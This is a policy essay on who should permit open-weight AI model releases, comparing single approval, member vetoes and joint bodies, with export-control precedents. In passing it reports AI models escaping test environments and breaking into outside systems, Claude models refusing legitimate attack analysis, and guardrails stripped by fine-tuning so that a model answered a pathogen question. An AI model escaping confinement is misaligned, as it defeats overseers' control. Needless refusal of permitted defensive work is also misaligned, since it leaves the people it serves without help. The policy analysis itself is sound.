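# One Approval, Any Veto or a Joint Vote: Who Should Decide on Releases of Open-Weight AI Models

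## What is being decided, and three rules for deciding it

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Developers in China, the United States and France release models this way, and businesses and researchers elsewhere build on them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. People who want help with a cyberattack or a pathogen can also use and modify them.

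Developers cannot take back an open-weight release, and a release in one country is in effect a release in all. A group of states that wanted to control these releases would therefore have to decide whose permission counts. They could let any one state approve a release for everyone, let any state block it, or have a common institution vote on behalf of all. The question is hypothetical for AI models, but states have long used similar rules in other fields, such as approving medicines and deciding on war and sanctions.

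### Weights and their release

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how much different aspects of the input count. Finding good values for them takes a great deal of computing, but using them takes far less. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Even this many weights can be stored as a file. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on servers it controls and offers access through a website or a programming interface, so it can refuse requests, shut accounts or withdraw the model altogether. A developer that publishes the file gives up this control.

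People often call such models "open source", which overstates what most developers share. A company that publishes only weights may keep back its training data and training code, and then nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, tried to tidy up the vocabulary with a *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*. They sorted releases into four tiers:

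- Open Source AI with Open Data: the developer gives away the weights, the code for running the model, the training code and the full training data, under an open-source licence.
- Open Source AI: the same, except that the developer may withhold data that it cannot legally or technically share, if it describes them in detail.
- Open Weights AI: only the weights and the code for running the model, under an open-source licence.
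- Weights Available AI: the weights and the code for running the model, under a licence that restricts their use, for instance to certain purposes or countries.

The tiers matter a good deal to someone who wants to study or rebuild a model, but much less to a regulator worried about misuse. The weights are released in every tier, and a licence does little to restrain someone who already has them. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this. "Open-weight release" therefore covers all four tiers when the question is who may permit a release.

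A release is final because people can copy the weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that anyone who has downloaded the weights can pass them on, and that the developer then cannot recall them and has no "kill switch". *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a week after release can publish a warning or a safer version, but the old version stays in circulation.

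The safeguards also can't be relied on to last. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but the effect of that training is stored in the weights, which every user can now change. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can remove it at little cost. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. MacCarthy gives an example in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus in a laboratory, and told it that he wanted to start a pandemic. The model answered, though its answer may not have been a working recipe. The original model's developer had no way to prevent the exchange.

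A regulator can reasonably test a closed model with its filters on, as customers will use it. A developer that releases open weights in effect releases every version that others can make from them, so tests of the original alone show little about the versions that cause concern. Some judgements will also be wrong. CNAS notes that reliable measures of dangerous capabilities are lacking, and that an open model that passes a badly set threshold spreads worldwide.

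The choice of rule therefore matters more for published weights than for most goods. Under ordinary mutual recognition, a state accepts another state's product tests, but it still admits the product to its own market and can stop sales if something goes wrong. With published weights, one permission takes effect everywhere. A state that refuses gains little protection, because its residents can download the file and attackers abroad can use it against targets inside its borders.

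A national ban can still give a little protection after weights are published. MacCarthy argues that most people get weights from a public platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that a national ban can reach those services. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise holds that export controls can work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. The argument is strongest for very large models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill about 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, whereas some smaller models run on a personal device. But MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach facilities and users abroad, and he proposes international cooperation, above all with China, as the remedy.

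### Three rules

Suppose n states agree that nobody under their jurisdiction may publish the weights of a model above some capability level without permission. Each state, or the regulator that acts for it, is a member. For a working rule, the members must decide how many approvals a release needs, who may object, and what the default is, meaning what happens to an application if the deadline passes without a decision.

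Under **single-approval recognition**, the developer applies to one member. If that member approves, the release may go ahead and the other members must accept it. Silence should count as refusal, because otherwise one overworked regulator could allow a worldwide release just by missing a deadline. After a refusal, the developer could presumably apply to another member, unless the agreement rules out second applications.

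Under a **member veto**, any member can block a release. If the agreement requires every member's express consent, a member can do this simply by failing to reply. If silence counts as consent, a member that wants to block a release must object in time. The second version avoids waiting for states that have no AI specialists, but those states end up approving releases they could not examine.

Under the third rule, a **joint body** decides for all members by a set majority. A member may argue and vote against a release but cannot stop it alone, and must accept the result if it loses the vote. The natural default is again refusal, since a proposal without a majority fails. Members could instead agree that an application succeeds unless a majority votes it down before the deadline.

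The three rules differ in the number of approvals, k, that a release requires from a group of n members. Single-approval recognition sets k = 1 and the member veto sets k = n. A joint body in which each member has one vote lies between them. Under any of these rules, n − k + 1 refusals are always enough to stop a release, because too few members remain to supply k approvals. The figures for a group of nine members are as follows.

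| Rule | Approvals needed (k) | Refusals that always stop a release (n − k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-approval recognition | 1 | 9 |
| Joint body, simple majority | 5 | 5 |
| Joint body, two-thirds majority | 6 | 4 |
| Member veto | 9 | 1 |

The same formula can account for silence. Suppose a members approve, r refuse and s do not answer, so that a + r + s = n. If the agreement requires express approval, a release may go ahead when a ≥ k. If silence counts as approval, it may go ahead when a + s ≥ k, which is the same as r ≤ n − k. With k = n, the second condition becomes r = 0, so any member can veto a release, but only by expressly refusing. With k = 1, it becomes r ≤ n − 1, so a release would go ahead unless every member refused in time, which hardly any state would accept.

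A false approval permits a release that does more harm than good, and a false refusal stops one that would do more good than harm. As long as the members' judgements stay the same, raising k can only reduce false approvals and can only increase false refusals, so no value of k produces fewer of both errors than another.

The number k does not specify who assesses the model. Under single-approval recognition, one regulator tests the model and the other n − 1 rely on its work. Under a veto, each member may run its own tests, or all of them may read one lead member's report and decide whether to object. A joint body may have its own laboratory or assign the work to national agencies. Two agreements that both require five approvals out of nine can therefore work quite differently. If nine agencies test separately, each needs expertise and access to the unreleased model, and the weights could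 leak from any of them. Having nine delegates vote on one report costs less and makes a leak less likely, but a mistake in the report may mislead all nine.

Drafters can also limit the grounds on which a member may refuse. A reasoned objection is a refusal to accept another member's approval that must rest on grounds listed in advance, such as a test in which the model gave real help with making a pathogen. Adding it to single-approval recognition gives the other members a way to refuse that they otherwise lack, and adding it to a veto stops members from objecting for reasons unrelated to the model. Either way, somebody has to decide whether a reason is good enough. If the members give that task to a committee that votes, they add a small joint body to a rule that was meant to work without one.

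### Who decides in December 2026

In most places, the developer decides whether to release a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that companies shared no standard for open release, so one could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a kind of model that another considered too dangerous to publish. They cite Meta as an example of how little a company's own policy may settle, because it released the weights of its most advanced series at the time without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The European Union's AI Act applies to open-weight models, but few other laws address both advanced capabilities and the publication of weights.

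The United States government tests some AI models before release, but apparently not open-weight ones. On 4 August 2026 officials discussed a new framework with AI companies. Under it, only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking would voluntarily submit them for testing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Open-weight models are exempt. These details are second-hand because the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

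Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the exemption exists because a review seems to have little effect when any user can strip out the safeguards, and because the administration wants American companies to build open models that can compete with cheap Chinese ones. MacCarthy attributes the exemption to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He rejects the argument about safeguards because people can also remove them from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on the closed one's outputs. He also points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for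 that to exempt the model from the tests a closed one would face.

The newest American commitments do not fill the gap. On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of an accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news outlet Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as the companies involved. They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, so the accord covers some developers of open models. But an auditor hired by a company has no power to permit or forbid a release on behalf of the state. Meanwhile, the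 Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

China has gone further towards requiring national permission, which matters because most capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin observed in September. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control catalogue. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The banned group includes core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

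The draft is lenient on open releases. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers falls outside the controls, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, explain that these licences would be automatic, so a developer could export practically as soon as it had filed. The developer would still have to notify the ministry, however, and officials could later make approval less automatic. Automatic licensing would presumably not help with a technology on the forbidden list, such as AI that generates and mutates malicious code.

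Exporters must already register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the two ministries' joint announcement. The requirement runs from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must give the recipient and the destination country on the form, details that suit a sale between two firms better than a file on a public website, but open releases go through the same procedure. By 22 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-affiliated account that *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites. MiniMax's stock-exchange notice, which Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026) reproduces, covers both recent models and models the company had yet to release.

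Beijing has considered stricter measures. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was a ban on public release, according to CNAS. Other states have no formal part in Beijing's decision, although it affects them as soon as the weights are released.

No international agreement of any of the three kinds governs open-weight releases. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025 and found no international consensus. The declaration from that year's AI summit in Paris, which had 64 signatories but not the United States or the United Kingdom, endorsed open-source AI without dealing with the special problems of advanced models. The G7 ministers came closer to the topic in 2026 with their Vision, which staff of the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that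 maintains a definition of open source, helped to draft over three months. The ministers agreed a wider G7 (2026) declaration on digital policy in Paris on 29 May. But the Vision is by its own terms a "non-binding reference". It encourages developers to state which parts of a model they are sharing, and contains no procedure for permitting or refusing a release. AsiaOne reports that in September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, but neither is a rule on releases.

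Where no law requires permission, k is zero, and a developer there can release a model to the whole world. Even if every state had its own licensing law, a release approved by one lenient state could reach all the others. This would be much like single-approval recognition, except that the other states would never have agreed to rely on that state's judgement or on a common standard for its tests.

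## The case for letting one member's approval count for all

Single-approval recognition would bring this situation under an agreement, and the approving state might have to answer to the other members for a bad decision. Nobody seems to have proposed the rule for open-weight models, though some writers want states to accept one another's AI evaluations or certificates, and others defend open weights against restrictions in general. An advocate of the rule could use many of both groups' arguments.

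### Proposals to recognise AI assessments

The idea that regulators might rely on each other's work on AI is a few years old. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit, wrote that institutions with closely aligned functions could recognise each other's work. Later proposals differ in how much of the decision the receiving state would give up.

The most modest proposals for mutual recognition cover only measurements. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute could "mutually recognise evaluation results". The AI Office could then rely on a British finding about a model's knowledge of biological weapons, for example, a field in which the British institute has made great progress. It would still decide for itself how much risk to accept, since the paper lets each side tailor risk thresholds to its own priorities. Tests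 that need sensitive information would stay separate.

*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing agreements under which a model approved under one framework, such as the EU's AI Act, could operate in American or Asian markets if it met a shared baseline of safety and ethical requirements. This comes close to single approval, but it concerns market access, which a state can later withdraw.

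In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, instead asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules once it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. California would accept the developer's commitment to another regime rather than a verdict on any particular model.

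Recognition already works for simpler products. According to the UK government (2025), smart devices with a valid Japanese or Singaporean security label need no additional British statement of compliance, because the labels' requirements match or exceed the British ones. The arrangement with Singapore took effect on 1 January 2026 and is meant to reduce duplicated testing (Digital Policy Alert, *Singapore and United Kingdom signed Memorandum of Understanding on mutual recognition*, 2025). European regulators have long relied on each other's assessments of medicines.

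### What defenders of open weights have asked for

Defenders of open weights have mostly addressed American policymakers. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July 2026. Microsoft's copy of the letter has a much longer list of signatories, which also includes Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

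They argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition keeps prices down. They concede the loss of control after release but answer that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They want policymakers to pay for shared datasets and wider access to computing power, and to avoid premature restrictions. They do not discuss how several governments should decide together on a release.

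Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a case where an open-weight model helped defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed Claude models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. It then made progress with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

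This is good evidence that stopping a release can leave someone worse protected, but it does not show whether releasing GLM-5.2 did more good than harm. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which defends open models, mentions that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to remove the model's safety controls.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) comes closest to proposing a decision rule. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only for an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. If necessary, developers could have to obtain an outside evaluation before release. However, this test is a standard of proof, which a joint body could apply just as well as a single regulator. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also warns against restricting access, but favours a multilateral institution with a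 role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Why one approval might be enough

Testing the same weights nine times by the same method is expensive and may reveal little after the first test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies will not want to supply the same information repeatedly or wait through many rounds of evaluations that yield the same evidence. Having fewer testers also means fewer opportunities for leaks, which Thurnherr and colleagues also worry about.

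Most countries could not do the tests well. Thurnherr and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the EU's AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations. Lehane says California cannot do testing that requires access to sensitive information and national security expertise, and the same must be true of many small countries. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. Under single-approval recognition, a small country could rely on a large one's laboratory without paying for its own.

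Small states may also have the most to gain from the models themselves. Gomes cites a count that found only 30 countries hosting public cloud regions with GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. A country without such chips can download a small model and adapt it on ordinary servers, which is much easier than training one from scratch.

A single approval is also quick, since only one agency has to finish its work. Suppose each of nine agencies meets a 60-day deadline 90% of the time, independently of the others. All nine then meet it only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the time. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, a rule that requires all nine approvals would cause most applications to fail because of delay alone.

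Letting silence count as consent would avoid this, but models could then be released without review when regulators fell behind. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's blueprint for an American law, under which a federal agency must evaluate advanced models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if it misses the deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as the agency could keep up. With single approval, a developer could turn to a less busy member, so the agreement could keep treating silence as refusal without holding up useful models.

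The rule would also stop any one government from withholding a useful model from everyone else. According to R Street Institute, the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 because of cyber risk, and both models went offline worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also attributes the shutdown to the government rather than a technical or business reason. In July, Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that the administration was blocking allies from the world's most powerful models.

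Both of Anthropic's models were closed, so the US government could cut off users abroad through one company. A member with a veto over open releases would have a similar power before publication, even over models from other countries. If one member's approval counted for all, a developer refused by the United States could apply to France or Japan, and the United States would have to accept an approval from either.

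Having several regulators to turn to might also protect against their shared caution. People blame a regulator when a model it approved helps an attacker, but hardly anyone notices the research that a refused model would have made possible. Companies can become cautious too. AI Frontiers observed in August 2025 that OpenAI and Meta were both moving toward keeping their best models closed, citing uncertain risks.

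If each member wrongly refuses a beneficial model with probability q, and the members err independently, all n refuse it with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.5 and n = 9, that is about 0.2%. The calculation assumes that a developer may apply to another member after a refusal. But regulators who read the same reports and fear the same headlines will not err independently. Each further application also gives a harmful model another chance of approval, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

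### What the other members would need

Members can sensibly rely on an approval only if they know what the approver tested, and at present they often would not. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Developers had followed all four of the paper's recommended evaluation approaches for only one family, and none of them for most families. Khan adds that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even a model's cyber capabilities or its ability to help with biological and chemical weapons.

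Governments have started to work on common methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, mainly to explore how to align their procedures, according to NIST, the US standards agency. AISI, the British institute, reports that the international network of such institutes has since completed its first guidance on best practice. OpenAI supports a standards effort called Appia, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists as one aim enabling national institutions to trust each other's work.

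Accrediting the testers would also help. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes a programme for private firms that was due to start by the third quarter of 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries, gives credit for belonging to existing international arrangements in which accreditation bodies recognise each other. Accreditation can show that a laboratory is competent, but it does not settle how dangerous a model must be before a regulator should refuse it.

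The broadest commitment so far is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. It commits them to a common evaluation framework and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format with a shared public repository. Britain, France, Canada and Japan signed, but the United States and China did not.

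Non-sensitive findings will not always be enough, because the most important evidence about a model's use for biological weapons is likely to be secret, and members who cannot see it must take the approver's word. Access to models can also depend on politics. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's institute new models before release, then reversed the decision, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the network of institutes as frayed after the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. An agreement would therefore need to oblige the approver to share its evidence. It would also need to oblige the approver to produce evidence on open-weight models, since the American review that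 MacCarthy criticises leaves them out.

The members would also need a way to deal with a careless regulator. They could re-examine a sample of each other's approvals, and stop recognising those of a regulator that kept missing dangers. They could also make a state pay for part of the damage caused by a model it approved. The Paris signatories accept that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they do not say that the approving state should pay. Khan finds a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which includes liability as a principle but leaves lawmakers to work out the standard.

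### Benefits at home, harm abroad

The main objection to single-approval recognition is that even a competent regulator with good evidence may have a reason to approve a harmful release. Its own country may get much of the benefit, for instance through the developer's profits, while the harm falls on everyone.

Let B be the total benefit of a release and H its total expected harm, and let b and h be the approving state's shares of each. The state gains from approval when bB > hH, which is the same as H < (b/h)B, while the members as a whole gain only when H < B. A state with 40% of the benefit and 10% of the harm would gain from a release whose expected harm was almost four times its benefit. Developers can choose where to apply, so they would tend to apply to the members with the highest b/h.

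The industry letter does little to ease this worry, because Nvidia and the other signatories present open weights largely as a source of American leadership, sovereignty and prosperity. Some of these gains, such as a lead over foreign competitors, are losses for other countries, so the members as a whole should not count them as benefits.

Advocates can reply that open weights spread their benefits unusually widely, because anyone may download them. Hugging Face, for example, defended itself with a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and China gained little from that. A state with 10% of the benefit (b) and 20% of the harm (h) would refuse any release whose total harm exceeded half its total benefit. That would be too cautious, so it would be useful for developers to be able to apply elsewhere. This reply is good for a model that earns its developer little and is mostly used abroad. It is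 weaker where the approving state hosts a leading developer or hopes to attract one. A large state has many potential targets for attack, which raises h, but a small state with one successful AI company might have a large b and a tiny h.

Another reply is that refusal also harms other countries, because a state that blocks a release deprives them of the model, just as the June shutdown deprived foreign users of Anthropic's. That is a fair criticism of vetoes, but it does not make a self-interested approval any less harmful.

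Liability addresses the objection more directly. If the approving state must compensate the other members for a fraction λ of their harm, it gains from approval when bB > [h + λ(1 − h)]H. Its interest matches the group's if λ = (b − h)/(1 − h), which is one third in the example where the state gets 40% of the benefit and 10% of the harm. Full compensation would make this state much too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but get only 40% of the benefit.

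Nobody could measure these shares precisely, and victims would struggle to prove which model an attacker had used, especially if someone had modified it. Peer review does not need such proof, but it can only prevent the regulator's next mistake. Compensation and peer review together might keep regulators honest about models whose worst effects are limited, such as more fraud or more routine cyberattacks. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, the damage might exceed anything the approving state could pay, and the other members would have good reason to want a say before the release.

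## The case for letting any member block a release

Under a member veto, one refusal would stop a release, so no state would have to live with a model that its own regulator considered too dangerous. Most arguments for the rule start from the fact that nobody can undo a release.

### Consent to a lasting risk

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Position Paper* that a poor decision anywhere about access to a model creates risks everywhere, perhaps indefinitely. They want international bodies to build a consensus on access but do not propose a veto. An advocate of the veto would go further and argue that a state should not be exposed without its consent to a risk it can neither keep out at its border nor end later.

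Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same point about finality on 27 July 2026, in a reply on Anthropic's website to an open letter signed by Nvidia and other companies. He wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But he rejected a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

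Amodei instead wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thinks testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. His reply supports the premise that a release is irreversible, but he does not say who should decide after the tests, so it is not an argument for or against a veto.

His company, Anthropic, also has a stake in the matter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) mentions accusations, which he rejects, that it wants to shield its closed models from competition. That is a reason to be careful with his estimate of the danger, but the letter's signatories also accept that developers lose control after release. They disagree with him about who gains from wide access. Amodei fears that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic virus, while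 a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a state that had no part in the approval could suffer enormous harm before it could protect itself.

Requiring every member's consent also lets members block a release when the approving state would keep the benefits and they would bear the harm. As before, B and H are a release's total benefit and expected harm, and bᵢ and hᵢ are member i's shares of them. Member i gains when bᵢB > hᵢH. If every member gains, and all the benefit and harm fall on members, adding up these inequalities gives B > H. So if members judge their own interests correctly, they will never all consent to a release that does the group more harm than good.

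### Time to find out more

Members can reverse a refusal but not a release, so it can be right to refuse even a model that will probably do good. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of net good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of net harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units. Now suppose that another year of tests would detect a harmful model with probability r and never misidentify a good one as harmful, but that the delay would reduce a good model's benefit by 30%. Waiting would prevent 0.2 × 30 × r = 6r units of expected harm and lose 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4 units of expected benefit. The members should therefore wait if r is above 0.4, even though releasing the model now has a positive expected value.

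This depends on the members learning something in the meantime. If r is only 0.1, they give up more than they gain. Refusals can also do lasting damage. Kembery and colleagues point out that safety researchers need access to models, and that now may be a critical period for their work if later models are more dangerous. A model that members approve after two years may be of little use to anyone.

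A joint body could also wait for better evidence, so this argument alone does not favour a veto. But members will disagree about r, and a veto lets one member that expects to learn something important delay the release without first convincing a majority.

### Secrets and sovereignty

Sometimes a member has a good reason to block a release but cannot share it. Suppose its intelligence service learns that a terrorist group is trying to grow a virus and is stuck at one step. The member then tests an unreleased model and finds that it explains this step well. Telling eight other governments might expose the source. With a veto, the member can block the release without explaining why, whereas in a joint body it would have to argue its case without its best evidence.

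Groups of states that coordinate their export controls already have trouble with secrecy. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office on four such groups, describes American worries about sharing two of the groups' information electronically, because much of it would be classified. If a member vetoes a release on secret grounds, the other members cannot tell whether those grounds are real or invented. They have to take the objector's word, as they would have to take the approver's under single-approval recognition. If they are wrong to trust the objector, they lose a useful model, at least for a while, but wrongly trusting an approver could do them much more harm.

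States may also be more willing to join an agreement in which nobody can outvote them on security. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, decides by consensus. It has grown from seven governments in 1975 to 48, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). This growth fits the argument but does not prove it, since governments may have joined for other reasons, such as smoother trade. And although the group sets its common guidelines by consensus, each government decides on its own exports, so joining never gave the others a veto over them.

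### Two keys for Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would be the hardest states to bring into an agreement where others could outvote them, and an agreement without China would not cover most of the capable open-weight models. One possible rule would therefore let developers in either country publish the most capable models only if both governments consented. Nobody seems to have published such a proposal.

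Existing proposals are more modest. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, define what counts as a genuine security threat from advanced AI, and form a working group on how each uses tests and restrictions. None of these steps would give either government a say over the other's releases, though an agreed definition of a threat could later become a ground for refusing one.

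The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) presents open weights as a promising subject for cooperation, because researchers anywhere can inspect them and check whether they comply with standards. That way, neither side has to trust the other blindly. But researchers can do this only after the weights are published. With two keys, each government would have to examine the other country's models while the weights were still secret, and a developer might reasonably fear that a rival would get a copy.

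It is also unclear who would decide for the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and departments that could contribute, none of which is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on releases, and finds a similar problem in China. The two governments would have to settle this first, then agree on which models to cover, presumably those above some level of ability in cyberattacks or biology, and on how to test them without handing over the weights. Even then, a French developer could publish without either government's approval, and every other country would still bear risks it had not consented to.

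### Kinds of veto

Vetoes differ in who holds them, whether they block a decision or only delay it, which grounds they allow, and whether silence counts as consent. The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), which controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, contains several kinds. A company normally needs a licence from one member state, but other member states can intervene in different ways.

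| Who may intervene | Grounds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A state where the goods are or will be located, for certain goods and destinations | Any | Its objection binds the licensing state. Silence for 10 working days counts as no objection. |
| Any member state | Its essential security interests | The two states consult for up to 10 working days, and the licensing state then decides. |
| A state through which the goods leave the EU | Overlooked information, changed circumstances or signs of a prohibited use | It can hold the goods while the licensing state reconsiders, for 10 working days or exceptionally 30. |
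| A state that has refused an essentially identical export | The reasons for its earlier refusal | The licensing state must consult it, but may still approve if it explains its decision to the others. |

Only a state where the goods are located has a true veto. The others can only make the licensing state listen or wait. For open weights, even a short delay could be valuable if it gave a worried member time to run a test the approver had left out. It would be of little use to a member that already had good evidence but could not persuade the approver, because the weights would still become public after 30 days.

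Drafters could also limit the veto to a few members, as the UN Charter does in the Security Council. Giving it only to states with good laboratories would avoid objections from states that cannot test models, but would deny many countries that bear the risk the right to refuse it. Drafters could instead tie the right to a contribution. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), a supplier that sells to a country outside the guidelines should first obtain an assurance that the buyer will ask for its consent before passing the goods on. Similarly, a state that supplied the chips for training a model could demand a say over the weights. This would favour the United States and do nothing for countries that supply no chips.

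### The no-undercut rule

The "no undercut" rule in export control is the closest thing to a veto that many states already operate. A weapons programme that cannot buy a chemical in one country may try another, so governments tell each other which licences they have refused. The rule is part of the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), which member governments use to keep their exports out of chemical and biological weapons. A member may license an export "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused "only … after consultations with that participant".

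Suppose Australia refuses to let a company sell a fermenter to a foreign laboratory and notifies the other members. If the laboratory then orders a similar fermenter from Japan, the Japanese authorities must consult Australia before granting a licence, though they may still grant it. This duty to consult applies to sales that are "essentially identical" to the one refused. For equipment, that means the same or similar specifications and performance and the same recipient; for a chemical or biological agent, it must be the same substance or organism. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decided on a similar procedure in 1992 for equipment and technology with both nuclear and other uses.

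The duty to consult lasts until the refusal expires or the refusing state withdraws it. The Australia Group's guidelines set no fixed term. In the EU's version, states must review their refusals every three years, and at the third review a state that wants to maintain one must explain why. Similar reviews would suit AI models well, perhaps at much shorter intervals, because a model that seems dangerous today may add little to what is freely available a year later.

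The rule has considerable gaps. The Australia Group does not apply it to refusals under "catch-all" provisions, which let governments stop suspicious exports of goods not on the control lists. Its guidelines also leave the decision to each government's "sole and sovereign judgment". The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding either, although its members agree to apply them through national law.

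Members also have to report their refusals, and in the past many did not. GAO found in 2002 that the United States had not told the Australia Group about 27 exports it had refused. The State Department said its reasons were unrelated to chemical and biological weapons, but the group's secretariat thought the United States should have reported the refusals anyway. In each of the four groups GAO examined, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported a refusal. Some may have had none to report, and others discouraged companies from applying. Three of the groups had a no-undercut rule but did not share information on approvals, so members could hardly check whether anyone had broken it.

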